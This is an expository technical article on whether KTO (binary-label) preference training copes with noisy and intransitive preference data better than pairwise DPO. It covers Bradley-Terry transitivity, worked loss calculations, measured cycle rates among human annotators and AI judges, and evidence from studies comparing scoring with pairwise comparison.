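# Intransitive and noisy preference data: do binary-label training methods handle it better than pairwise ones?

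## Preference labels, binary labels and the two ways of training on them

Preference training adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that its responses come closer to what people want. The human judgments it uses come in two formats. A pairwise preference records that, for one prompt, an annotator chose response A over response B. A binary label marks a single response as desirable or undesirable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for pairwise data, abbreviated DPO. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for binary data, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and argued that it has better worst-case results when the judgments are noisy or inconsistent.

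Suppose a developer asks three annotators about three answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?". Answer A is short, B is thorough and C is vivid. Ann ranks them A, B, C. Ben ranks them B, C, A. Carla ranks them C, A, B. Each of the three has a coherent taste, and yet two out of three put A above B, two out of three put B above C, and two out of three put C above A. No ranking of the answers agrees with the majority on every pair. (Voting theorists know this as the Condorcet paradox.)

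The developer now has nine pairwise records. She can train on the pairs directly with DPO, split each pair into one answer labeled good and one labeled bad and train with KTO, or go back to the annotators and ask them to judge each answer by itself. The best choice depends partly on what is wrong with her data, and the debate about KTO has tended to use "noisy" and "intransitive" loosely for several different faults.

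### Contradictions, cycles and label flips

Preference data contain a contradiction when they include both "A over B" and "B over A" for the same prompt. The developer's data contain one because Ann and Carla chose A over B and Ben chose B over A. A single annotator can also produce a contradiction by judging the same pair differently on two days.

A cycle, or intransitivity in the strict sense, exists when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It needs at least three responses, so contradictory labels on a single pair do not form a cycle. The sky example has a cycle in the majority vote even though no annotator has one. Individuals can also have cyclic preferences. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. An annotator might pick A over B for accuracy, B over C for tone, and C over A for brevity.

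A label flip is a recorded preference that reverses the one the annotator held, or would hold on reflection. For example, Ann prefers A to B but clicks the wrong button, so the file records "B over A". The mistake can't be detected from that record alone.

The three faults can look the same in a file. If Ann's slip happens on the comparison of A with C instead, her records show A over B, B over C and C over A, the same records that a person with a truly circular preference would produce. A file with one "A over B" and one "B over A" could reflect a real disagreement or one error.

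### What the Bradley-Terry model allows

Pairwise training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each response a single score $s$. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of about 0.85 gives 70%. The model rules out cycles in two lines:

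If $P(A \succ B) > \tfrac12$ then $s_A > s_B$, and if $P(B \succ C) > \tfrac12$ then $s_B > s_C$.

So $s_A > s_C$, which means $P(A \succ C) > \tfrac12$, and C cannot be the favourite against A.

Statisticians distinguish several degrees of order in such probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity, as Toyoda (2026) defines it in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity, as *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* formulates it, requires under the same two conditions that the probability of A beating C be at least the larger of the other two probabilities. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, add a moderate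 version, which requires at least the smaller of the two, and state that Bradley-Terry implies strong, strong implies moderate, and moderate implies weak. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a short proof that Bradley-Terry implies strong transitivity. If the scores of A, B and C are in descending order, the gap from A to C is at least as wide as the gap from A to B or from B to C, and a function that never decreases keeps that order when it turns gaps into probabilities.

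Data can break the Bradley-Terry model without containing a cycle. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Under the model, A must then beat C about 84% of the time. If annotators choose A over C only 60% of the time, weak transitivity holds and the items can still be ranked A, B, C, but strong transitivity fails and no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. This milder failure seems to be the more common one in research on choices between lotteries. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found many violations of strong transitivity but little evidence against weak transitivity.

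The Bradley-Terry model rules out cycles in the underlying probabilities but not in individual records. If we collect one judgment per pair in the same example, where the Bradley-Terry probability of A over C is 84%, the three records will be A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.16, or nearly 8%. They will form the reverse cycle about as often. About 15% of such triples would therefore look cyclic even though the population's preferences are transitive. Distinguishing a real cycle from chance takes many comparisons of each pair; the simulations in Toyoda use between 100 and 900.

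### The DPO loss

Before DPO, developers mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a separate reward model, a network that outputs one score per response, to the pairwise data. They then trained the language model to produce responses that scored highly, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model.

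Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate network. The best policy for that second step has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn the equation round and the reward becomes $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio (the trained model's probability over the reference model's), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so that last term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the language model's own probabilities:

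$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \rho_w - \beta \rho_l\big)$$

averaged over all records. The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). Each $\rho$ is a log-ratio: $\rho_w$ is the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$, and $\rho_l$ is the same quantity for $y_l$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implied reward, which is positive when training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model and negative when training has made it less likely.

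Beta determines how far the model must move to fit a given preference. To fit a 70% preference for A over B, the implied rewards must differ by 0.85. That requires the two log-ratios to differ by 8.5 when $\beta = 0.1$ but only by 1.7 when $\beta = 0.5$, so a larger beta keeps the model much closer to where it started.

### The KTO loss

KTO starts from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory people value an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, they grow less sensitive as they move away from that point, and losses weigh on them more than gains of the same size. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the overall shape but replaced Kahneman and Tversky's power function, which proved numerically unstable in training, with the logistic function. For one labelled response the loss is

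$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_y - v(x,y)$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta (r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta (z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The implied reward $r$ is again the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, but without beta in front. Beta is now inside the value function, where it sets how quickly the value levels off as $r$ moves away from the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that its effect in practice resembles that of beta in DPO.

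The reference point $z_0$ is KTO's main structural novelty. DPO compares a chosen response with the one response it was preferred to, while KTO compares every response with $z_0$, the average log-ratio over everything the model might write for the prompt (formally, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trained model from the reference model). This is meant to prevent the model from lowering its loss by bluntly raising the reward of a desirable response, since that would also raise $z_0$ and the loss would not fall.

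Computing that average properly would require sampling from the model at every step, which is slow, so KTO uses a rougher estimate. Within each small batch, it pairs every prompt with a response that belongs to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces the average with zero if it is negative. All examples in the batch share this estimate, which shifts the value function but has no gradient passed through it. The KTO paper acknowledges that the estimate is biased. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for its open-source implementation, recommends at least four examples per step because smaller batches give a poor estimate.

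The label weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, for desirable and undesirable examples, play the role of loss aversion in KTO. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO sets both weights to 1 by default, so the standard version weights gains and losses equally. Developers use the weights mainly to correct for an imbalanced dataset. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues would keep $\lambda_U$ at 1 and set $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15.

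### One record through both losses

In an example record, an annotator chose A over B. The reference model gives A a log-probability of −120 and B one of −110, which are normal values because any whole answer has a tiny probability. Partway through training, the current model gives A −124 and B −104. The log-ratios, current minus reference, are therefore −4 for A and +6 for B, so training on other examples has so far pushed the model the wrong way on this pair. Beta is 0.1.

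For DPO, the implied rewards are −0.4 and +0.6, and the margin between them is −1.0. The loss is $-\log \sigma(-1.0)$, about 1.31. The gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the model's parameters, has a weight of $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$. Multiplying this by beta gives 0.073. DPO applies this same value to both responses, raising the log-probability of A and lowering that of B.

KTO needs the record split in two, with A labeled desirable and B undesirable. It also needs a reference point, $z_0$, which is 2 if the mismatched log-ratios in a batch of four are 3, 1, −1 and 5. A lies 6 below the reference point, which gives $\sigma(-0.6) = 0.35$ and a loss of 0.65. B lies 4 above it, on the wrong side for an undesirable response, which gives $\sigma(-0.4) = 0.40$ and a loss of 0.60. The weight in the KTO gradient is $\sigma$ times $1 - \sigma$, which is 0.23 for A and 0.24 for B. Multiplying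 by beta gives a push of 0.023 toward A and a separate push of 0.024 away from B.

If B's label disappeared from the data, KTO would still push A upward by the same amount for the same $z_0$, while DPO would have no pair to train on. DPO's weight approaches 1 as the model orders the pair more wrongly, whereas KTO's weight peaks at one quarter at the reference point and shrinks on both sides. Moving from DPO to KTO therefore changes both the label format and the shape of the loss. The raw sizes of the pushes are a poor guide to which method learns faster, because developers compensate through the learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's.

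### Turning pairs into binary labels

Most public feedback datasets in academic use contain preferences, so researchers often start KTO experiments by splitting each pair into two examples, with the chosen response labelled desirable and the rejected response undesirable. Hugging Face's KTO trainer does this automatically when it receives paired data, labelling the chosen text "True" and the rejected text "False".

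In the sky example, the conversion turns nine records into eighteen marks. Each answer took part in six comparisons and won three, so each gets three good marks and three bad ones. Its win share, the fraction of its comparisons that it won, is one half. The conversion keeps how often each answer won but discards which answer it beat, so the converted data no longer shows the cycle.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption behind the conversion naive and expect a subtler scheme to do better. When an annotator chooses between two excellent answers, the rejected one is labeled undesirable, and when both answers are poor, the chosen one is labeled desirable. If the recorded preference is flipped, both answers get the wrong label.

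Native binary labels are collected when a user reads a single reply and presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The record holds the prompt, the response and the mark. Because users don't compare replies, a strict user and a lenient one can mark the same reply differently even when they agree about which of two replies is better. Such marks can contradict each other, but they can't record a preference cycle.

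An experiment with converted labels gives both methods the same human judgments, so it tests the effects of the conversion and the loss. It cannot show whether people judge more consistently when they see one response at a time. Testing that requires native labels, but the judgments then change too, so any gain might come from the annotators or from the loss. One variant in the KTO paper falls between these cases. It kept only one response per prompt, which cut the OpenAssistant training data by 72% and left no pairs, but the remaining labels still came from comparisons.

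### When KTO's authors would use each

Ethayarajh and colleagues call KTO the natural choice when feedback is already binary, especially when the numbers of good and bad examples are very unequal. For paired data, their advice depends on how noisy and intransitive the preferences are. If there is sufficiently little noise and intransitivity, they expect DPO to work better, because KTO runs some risk of underfitting, or failing to learn patterns that are hard but real. A lower beta and more passes over the data reduce that risk. If there is enough noise and intransitivity, they expect KTO to work better because of its worst-case guarantees, based on a theorem about two responses with contradictory labels.

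They give no figure for "enough", but they think most existing data fall on the noisy, intransitive side. Public datasets pool feedback from many people whose preferences probably contradict one another to some extent, and even model-generated feedback can be noisy and intransitive. They think this explains why KTO matched or beat DPO in their experiments.

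## How often preference data contain cycles, contradictions and errors

Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that most preference data are noisy and intransitive, but measurements of how common each fault is are patchy. Figures for annotator agreement are fairly easy to find, and several recent papers count cycles in AI judges' verdicts. Few papers report cycle rates for people judging model responses, partly because of how developers build human datasets.

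### Where the inconsistencies come from

Many inconsistencies begin with two answers that are about equally good. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs for training reward models and found conversations in which the user asks something vague and both answers request clarification, differing only in phrasing. An annotator who has to pick one is close to guessing at random. If an annotator guesses at random on all three pairs among three answers, there are eight equally likely outcomes. Six are rankings and two are cycles, so guessing produces a cycle a quarter of the time.

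A small but real difference can have a similar effect. In *ELSPR*, a study of AI judges, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of a just noticeable difference from psychophysics. On a scale from yellow to orange, for example, people struggle to tell neighbouring shades apart. Suppose A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, with both gaps too small to notice. The annotator guesses on those two pairs and may record B over A and C over B. The gap between A and C is big enough to see, so she correctly records A over C, and the three records form a cycle.

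Conflicting criteria can produce cycles even when the judge never guesses. In another example from Yu and colleagues, a judge compares answers on rigour, richness and vividness and prefers whichever wins on two of the three. The judge ranks three answers A, B, C on rigour; B, C, A on richness; and C, A, B on vividness. It will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time. Ann, Ben and Carla held the same three rankings in the sky example. Yu and colleagues argue for both causes by example but do not measure how often either occurs.

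Presentation order matters most when the answers are close in quality. An annotator who leans toward whichever answer comes first will contradict herself when the same two answers swap places. She will also produce a cycle if she sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias but doubles the number of comparisons.

Some labels are plain mistakes. Liu and colleagues found pairs on which only a domain expert could easily identify the better answer, and their annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. A single mistake usually doesn't create a cycle. A slip on A and C gives Ann one, but reversing either of her other two verdicts produces an orderly ranking that happens to be wrong. If each verdict is independently wrong with probability $e$, the chance that a triple looks cyclic is

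$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

so a 5% error rate makes just under 5% of triples cyclic, and a 20% error rate makes 16% cyclic. Errors that follow a fixed rule escape this count altogether. A judge that always picks the longer answer errs whenever the shorter one is better, and it never produces a cycle.

### Consistent annotators, cyclic data

Pooling can create a cycle even when nobody guesses, wavers or slips. The nine verdicts of the sky example look like this:

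| Annotator (ranking) | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (A, B, C) | A | B | A |
| Ben (B, C, A) | B | B | C |
| Carla (C, A, B) | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

Each annotator's row fits a ranking, but the majority row doesn't. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections and credit Condorcet with formalising it later.

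The cycle can also appear without a majority vote. Many datasets hold one judgment per pair, from whichever annotator was free. If the developer gives each of the three pairs to an annotator drawn at random, the verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" each have a probability of two thirds. All three occur together with probability 8/27, and the reverse cycle has probability 1/27. A third of such triples would therefore be cyclic, compared with a quarter if the verdicts were coin tosses.

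Ann, Ben and Carla's combination of rankings is unlikely to arise by chance, though. Suppose each annotator held one of the six possible rankings at random. Whatever the first annotator's ranking, a majority cycle requires the other two to hold its two rotations, one each. That happens in 2 of 36 cases, or 5.6% of the time. With a very large number of random rankers, the figure rises to about 8.8%, a standard result in voting theory.

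Prompts with more responses have more triples that could form a cycle. The third column below is the number of triples multiplied by the 5.6% from the random trio. The last column is based on the fact that only $n!$ of the $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible sets of verdicts on $n$ responses are rankings.

| Responses per prompt | Triples | Expected majority cycles with three random rankers | Chance of at least one cycle if every verdict is a coin toss |
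|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.22 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.56 | 88% |
| 8 | 56 | 3.1 | over 99.9% |

Real annotators' preferences overlap a good deal, so these numbers are far too high to use as forecasts. But they show why the share of prompts with at least one cycle means little without the number of responses per prompt.

### What human data show

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) is the largest collection relevant to this question, with 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, but it cannot be used to estimate how often human preferences form cycles. The paper tests only AI judges for transitivity. Nearly all of the human preferences come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment is preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher vote score. A rule that gives each comment a single score, like the Bradley-Terry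 model, cannot produce cycles, however much the voters disagreed. A smaller part comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompt, so there is usually no third answer to complete a cycle.

In a collection of 4,030 jokes, each joke appears in 14 pairs, and five annotators judged each pair. Chawla and colleagues, who use part of the collection, report that a chain of "funnier than" verdicts leads from any joke to any other and back again, so no single ranking can agree with all the verdicts. But one vote out of five seems to be enough to form a link in the chain, so ordinary split votes may explain much of this result. The result also doesn't show how often cycles occur.

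The same paper offers some evidence that pooling mixes opposed standards. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable collision. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of rankings to the pooled votes on 50 kinds of pedestrian. The ranking with the most weight (59%) favors sparing children and pregnant women. A second (26%) favors sparing doctors and executives at the expense of those groups, and a third has the remaining 15%. A single average ranking would hide the second view almost completely. Because the votes are pooled, the 26% could reflect a minority of people or a view that everyone holds some of the time, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nothing independent confirms the inferred rankings. The dilemmas also differ greatly from choosing between two chatbot answers.

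AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers to open-ended instructions, has around 650 questions with two answers each and four human annotators per question. Yu and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 65.7% among its annotators; random choices would give 50%. The implied error rate depends on why they disagreed. Suppose every question has a correct choice and each annotator independently picks it with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 65.7% when $q$ is about 0.78, so about 22% of the labels would be flipped. If the annotators simply had different tastes, the agreement rate could be 65.7% with no flipped labels.

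Liu and colleagues get somewhat closer to the error rate, because they had a stricter set of labels to compare with. Their "gold" labels came from trained annotators who followed written guidelines for each pair and could use search engines and AI assistants. The team then labelled the same pairs again in several ways:

| Method of relabelling | Agreement with gold, objective pairs | Agreement with gold, subjective pairs |
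|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

Unaided people disagreed with the gold labels on 19% of objective pairs, and these disagreements probably include many real mistakes, such as missing a false claim because they didn't look it up. The 24% disagreement on subjective pairs is harder to interpret, since careful people can differ about tone or detail. Both figures may be too low for ordinary data, because Liu and colleagues prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those on which an annotator couldn't decide.

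Their training results suggest that much public preference data is labelled backwards. The pipeline discarded about 14 million of the 40 million pairs. When the team reversed the choice in discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average benchmark score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. That gain would be surprising if most of the original labels on those pairs had been right. They call this finding purely empirical and did not verify the reversed pairs. Over 99% of the dataset contains machine-written prompts or responses, and AI models supplied many of the labels, so the result is weak evidence of how often people err.

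Liu and colleagues do not count cycles, but they say cycles arise in near ties between answers that differ more in style than substance, in subjective tasks with several defensible best answers, and among groups of annotators with conflicting preferences. AI models classified roughly three quarters of the researchers' pairs as objective and a similar share as uncontroversial. The researchers report that the cycles and conflicting labels cluster in the remaining quarter.

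### Cycle rates for AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt to choose between two answers. AI judges now label a large part of the preference data, so how often their choices form cycles matters for training, though it is not evidence of how often people's choices do.

Jahan and colleagues found transitivity violations in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. These rates look high compared with others in the literature, perhaps partly because the tests exclude triples of answers whose first two comparisons already rule out a cycle. For example, if B beats both A and C, comparing A with C can't create a cycle, so Jahan and colleagues class the triple as not testable. A judge choosing at random would fail half of the testable triples, but only a quarter of all triples.

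If the percentages leave out untestable triples, they overstate how common cycles are among all triples. Cyclic triples are always testable, but a triple with a proper ranking is testable only when the shared answer is the middle one, which happens a third of the time if the answers come in random order. A violation rate of $v$ then means that an estimated $v/(3-2v)$ of all triples are cyclic, or about 1.6% for GPT-4o, 4.4% for Llama-4-Scout and 5.7% for Gemini-2.5-flash.

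Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted all triples from the start. They took 30 documents from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, and eight summaries of each document. Four AI judges compared every pair of summaries three times on each of four criteria. The results for coherence were:

| Judge | Cyclic triples, all documents | Documents with at least one cycle | Cyclic triples in the worst document |
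|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

The first two columns describe the same verdicts. Each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8% means nearly one cyclic triple for every two documents. Mistral-Small's worst document had 17 cyclic triples, more than the average of 14 that random verdicts would produce.

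The pattern fits the near-tie explanation, since Gupta and Kumar observe that the cycles concentrate in documents whose summaries differ subtly in quality. The share of affected documents was also highest for fluency, on which SummEval's summaries barely differ, reaching 66.7% for Llama-3.1-70B. Gupta and Kumar then removed the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but this didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones. They conclude that the cycles are sparse noise with no systematic direction. The test is rather coarse, because with only eight summarisation systems to rank, the gain for one judge and the loss for another each amount to a single pair of systems changing places.

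Yu and colleagues report a much larger figure, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but it is a share of responses and isn't comparable with the few percent of triples in the other studies. They asked the judge about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. Then they counted every response that belonged to a group of three or more connected by a loop of wins and ties. If A ties with B, B beats C, and C ties with A, all three responses count as non-transitive, even though they don't form a strict cycle. One loop can also include most of the seven responses to a question.

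A low cycle rate doesn't make a judge accurate either. GPT-4o was the most consistent of the three judges that Jahan and colleagues tested, yet it matched the human choice only 69% of the time, against 68% for the other two. In 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with people, it picked the longer answer. A consistent preference for longer answers would cause errors like these without causing any cycles. Swapping the order of the answers changed accuracy by only half a point for GPT-4o and about two points for the others. More verdicts than that may have changed, because changes that raised accuracy would have offset changes that lowered it.

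### Telling noise from real cycles

When a dataset holds one judgment per pair, a count of cycles is compatible with very different kinds of preference. If preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as they must under the Bradley-Terry model, and the judgments are independent, the expected share of cyclic triples can be anything up to 25%. To see why, take three answers with A the best and C the worst. Let $p$ be the larger of the probabilities $P(A \succ B)$ and $P(B \succ C)$, let $q$ be the smaller, and let $r$ be $P(A \succ C)$. The chance of a cycle in either direction is

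$$pq(1-r) + (1-p)(1-q)r$$

This expression never increases as $r$ grows, because $p$ and $q$ are both at least one half. Strong transitivity requires $r$ to be at least $p$, so the expression is largest when $r = p$, where it equals $p(1-p)$, which is at most a quarter.

The average rates for AI judges in the two triple counts are all far below that limit, so on their own they give no reason to reject Bradley-Terry. They don't confirm it either, because a real cycle in a few triples wouldn't show up in the average. A rate well above 25% over many triples would be evidence against the model, but it wouldn't prove that preferences are circular. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and A against C is a toss-up, half of the triples will look cyclic even though the average preferences aren't circular. Single-judgment counts are useful for comparing judges on the same material and finding prompts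 that deserve a second look.

Psychologists have argued for decades over apparent cycles in repeated judgments of the same pairs. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky claimed that individuals can have real cycles. He used a series of gambles in which each step slightly raised the chance of winning and reduced the prize. Between neighbouring gambles, some participants chose the bigger prize, apparently ignoring the small difference in odds. Between the two ends of the series, they chose the better odds. Tversky presented each pair twenty times, so occasional slips are a poor explanation for the pattern. However, he had picked his eight participants from a larger group because they showed this tendency in a preliminary session.

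Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, went back to Tversky's data and those of more than twenty other studies. They argued that many of the results fit people who hold a proper ranking at every moment but whose ranking changes from one moment to the next. Their case rests on a limit that anyone can check. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Whatever mixture of rankings a person moves through, the probabilities must therefore satisfy

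$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

Only data that exceed this limit by more than sampling error need real cycles to explain them. The sky example is exactly at the limit, with three probabilities of two thirds. If one person had Ann's, Ben's and Carla's tastes on different days, equally often, her average choices would form a cycle and so violate even weak transitivity, although she never held a circular preference. On this view, much of the apparent intransitivity comes from sampling error and from people changing their minds.

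Chawla and colleagues apply a similar explanation to language models. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each, covering jokes, Moral Machine pedestrians, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each model compared every pair of items repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings of the prompt. For each triple of items, they measured how far the choice probabilities fell short of strong transitivity. They then fitted the closest statistical model with a single ranking plus noise and simulated 1,000 datasets from it to see how large a shortfall sampling alone would create.

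The observed shortfall was larger than the simulated one for nearly every combination of model and task. It remained larger with the wording and order fixed, so neither can be the whole explanation. The typical excess was between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points per triple on the Moral Machine task, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations. The excess is strong evidence that a single Bradley-Terry ranking doesn't describe these models' choices. It is weaker evidence of cycles, because strong transitivity can fail while the items still have a clear order. But at least one violation was a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

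A mixture of several rankings usually predicted held-out comparisons as well as a single ranking did, or better. On the moral task, a mixture could reflect several sets of values, but city populations have only one correct ranking, and the inconsistency there comes from errors that concentrate on particular items. Denver, for example, is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. In the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's verdicts, two rankings with a combined weight of 41% put it third, almost level with New York, and the ranking with the most weight put it forty-first. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% on average. Collecting more verdicts from the same model would measure this split more precisely but would not correct the error.

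## Whether binary labels are more consistent than comparisons

Good/bad marks on single responses cannot form a cycle. A cycle would need the marks to imply both "A over B" and "B over C", so B would have to be marked both bad and good. Pooled marks can't form one either, because each response's share of good marks is a single score. Since even randomly assigned marks would produce no cycles, their absence from binary data is not evidence of consistent judgment, and the inconsistency appears in other forms.

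### Thresholds, strictness and lost distinctions

An annotator who judges one response at a time has to decide how good it must be to earn a good mark. If Ann, Ben and Carla each approve only of their favourite sky answer, every answer gets one good mark out of three, and the cycle becomes a three-way tie. If Ann is strict and approves only of A, while Ben and Carla each approve of their top two, A and C get two good marks each and B gets one. If Ben is the strict one instead, C comes last, and if Carla is, A does. Their rankings are the same in every case, so the results differ only because of where each person draws the line.

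Binary labels can be inconsistent even when users agree on which answer is better, because some users are stricter than others. Suppose everybody thinks B is better than C, but half of the users are lenient and approve of both answers, while the other half are strict and approve of neither. If one random user marks B and another marks C, the marks differ half the time, and when they do, they favour C as often as B. If users compared the two answers directly, they would all choose B. Collecting more marks doesn't help, because the approval rates of both answers settle at 50%. The rates would differ only if some users approved of B but not C.

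Real annotators differ a lot in how they use a scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares ratings and pairwise choices by experts in aesthetics. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and one annotator gave a 1 or a 5 to 10% of the items while another did so for 81%. One person's cutoff can also move. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that evaluators' biases may change over time.

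Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), who later co-authored the KTO paper, argue in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that giving everyone the same scale doesn't solve this. On a scale from 0 to 100, one annotator may stay between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Their scores can be combined properly only if they agree on the best and worst outcomes and give those outcomes the same values. Reference translations can create that agreement in machine translation, but good stories and chat replies vary too much for references to do the same.

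Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that coarse ratings can reverse an average preference. Let $u$ be the value that an annotator places on a text, between 0 and 5, and suppose she rounds it up to a whole number. Let $r$ be the amount that rounding adds. If model X is really better than model Y on average, the ratings still favour Y whenever

$$E[u_X] - E[u_Y] < E[r_Y] - E[r_X]$$

Suppose X writes two texts worth 2.9 each, and Y writes one worth 2.1 and one worth 3.1. X has the higher average, 2.9 against 2.6. If the scores are rounded up to whole numbers, X gets two 3s and Y gets a 3 and a 4, so Y wins. On a five-point scale, rounding can reverse the order only when the true averages are less than one point apart. A good/bad label has a single dividing line, so it can reverse the order even when the gap is larger. With the line at 3, Y gets one good label and X gets none, even if Y's weaker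 text is worth nothing.

### When people score and compare the same things

Shah and colleagues tested the two formats on seven Amazon Mechanical Turk tasks, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item or to pick the larger of two. They then turned the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error. Five tasks had known answers. The other two, on taglines and search results, had none, so "error" there means how often people disagreed with one another.

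| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |

Comparing items produced fewer errors than scoring them in every task, though the margin was small for taglines, one of the two tasks closest to judging chatbot answers. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one, which would explain why scores lose information that direct comparisons keep.

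Scoring can still win overall, because a number between 0 and 100 carries more information than a choice between two items. Shah and colleagues worked out how much noise would cancel that advantage. With $n$ judgments spread evenly over $d$ items, the best achievable error per item (in the worst case) is $d\sigma_c^2/n$ for scores, where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in one score. For comparisons with noise $\sigma_o$, it lies between

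$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on how widely the items' qualities vary relative to the noise and is never more than a quarter. Both errors fall at the same rate as judgments accumulate, so the choice comes down to the noise. But the bounds are very loose. They guarantee that comparing is better only if the variance of the scoring noise is at least 80 times that of the comparing noise, and that scoring is better only if it is less than a five-thousandth. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a follow-up, likewise makes the choice depend on the two noise levels and the range of qualities. The practical advice in the earlier paper is to try both formats on a few items with known answers.

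The theorem does not favour binary labels in particular. Like a comparison, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, so it lacks the extra information that compensates for noisy scores. But deciding whether an answer is acceptable may be much easier than guessing a distance in miles, and none of the seven tasks involved a yes-or-no judgment.

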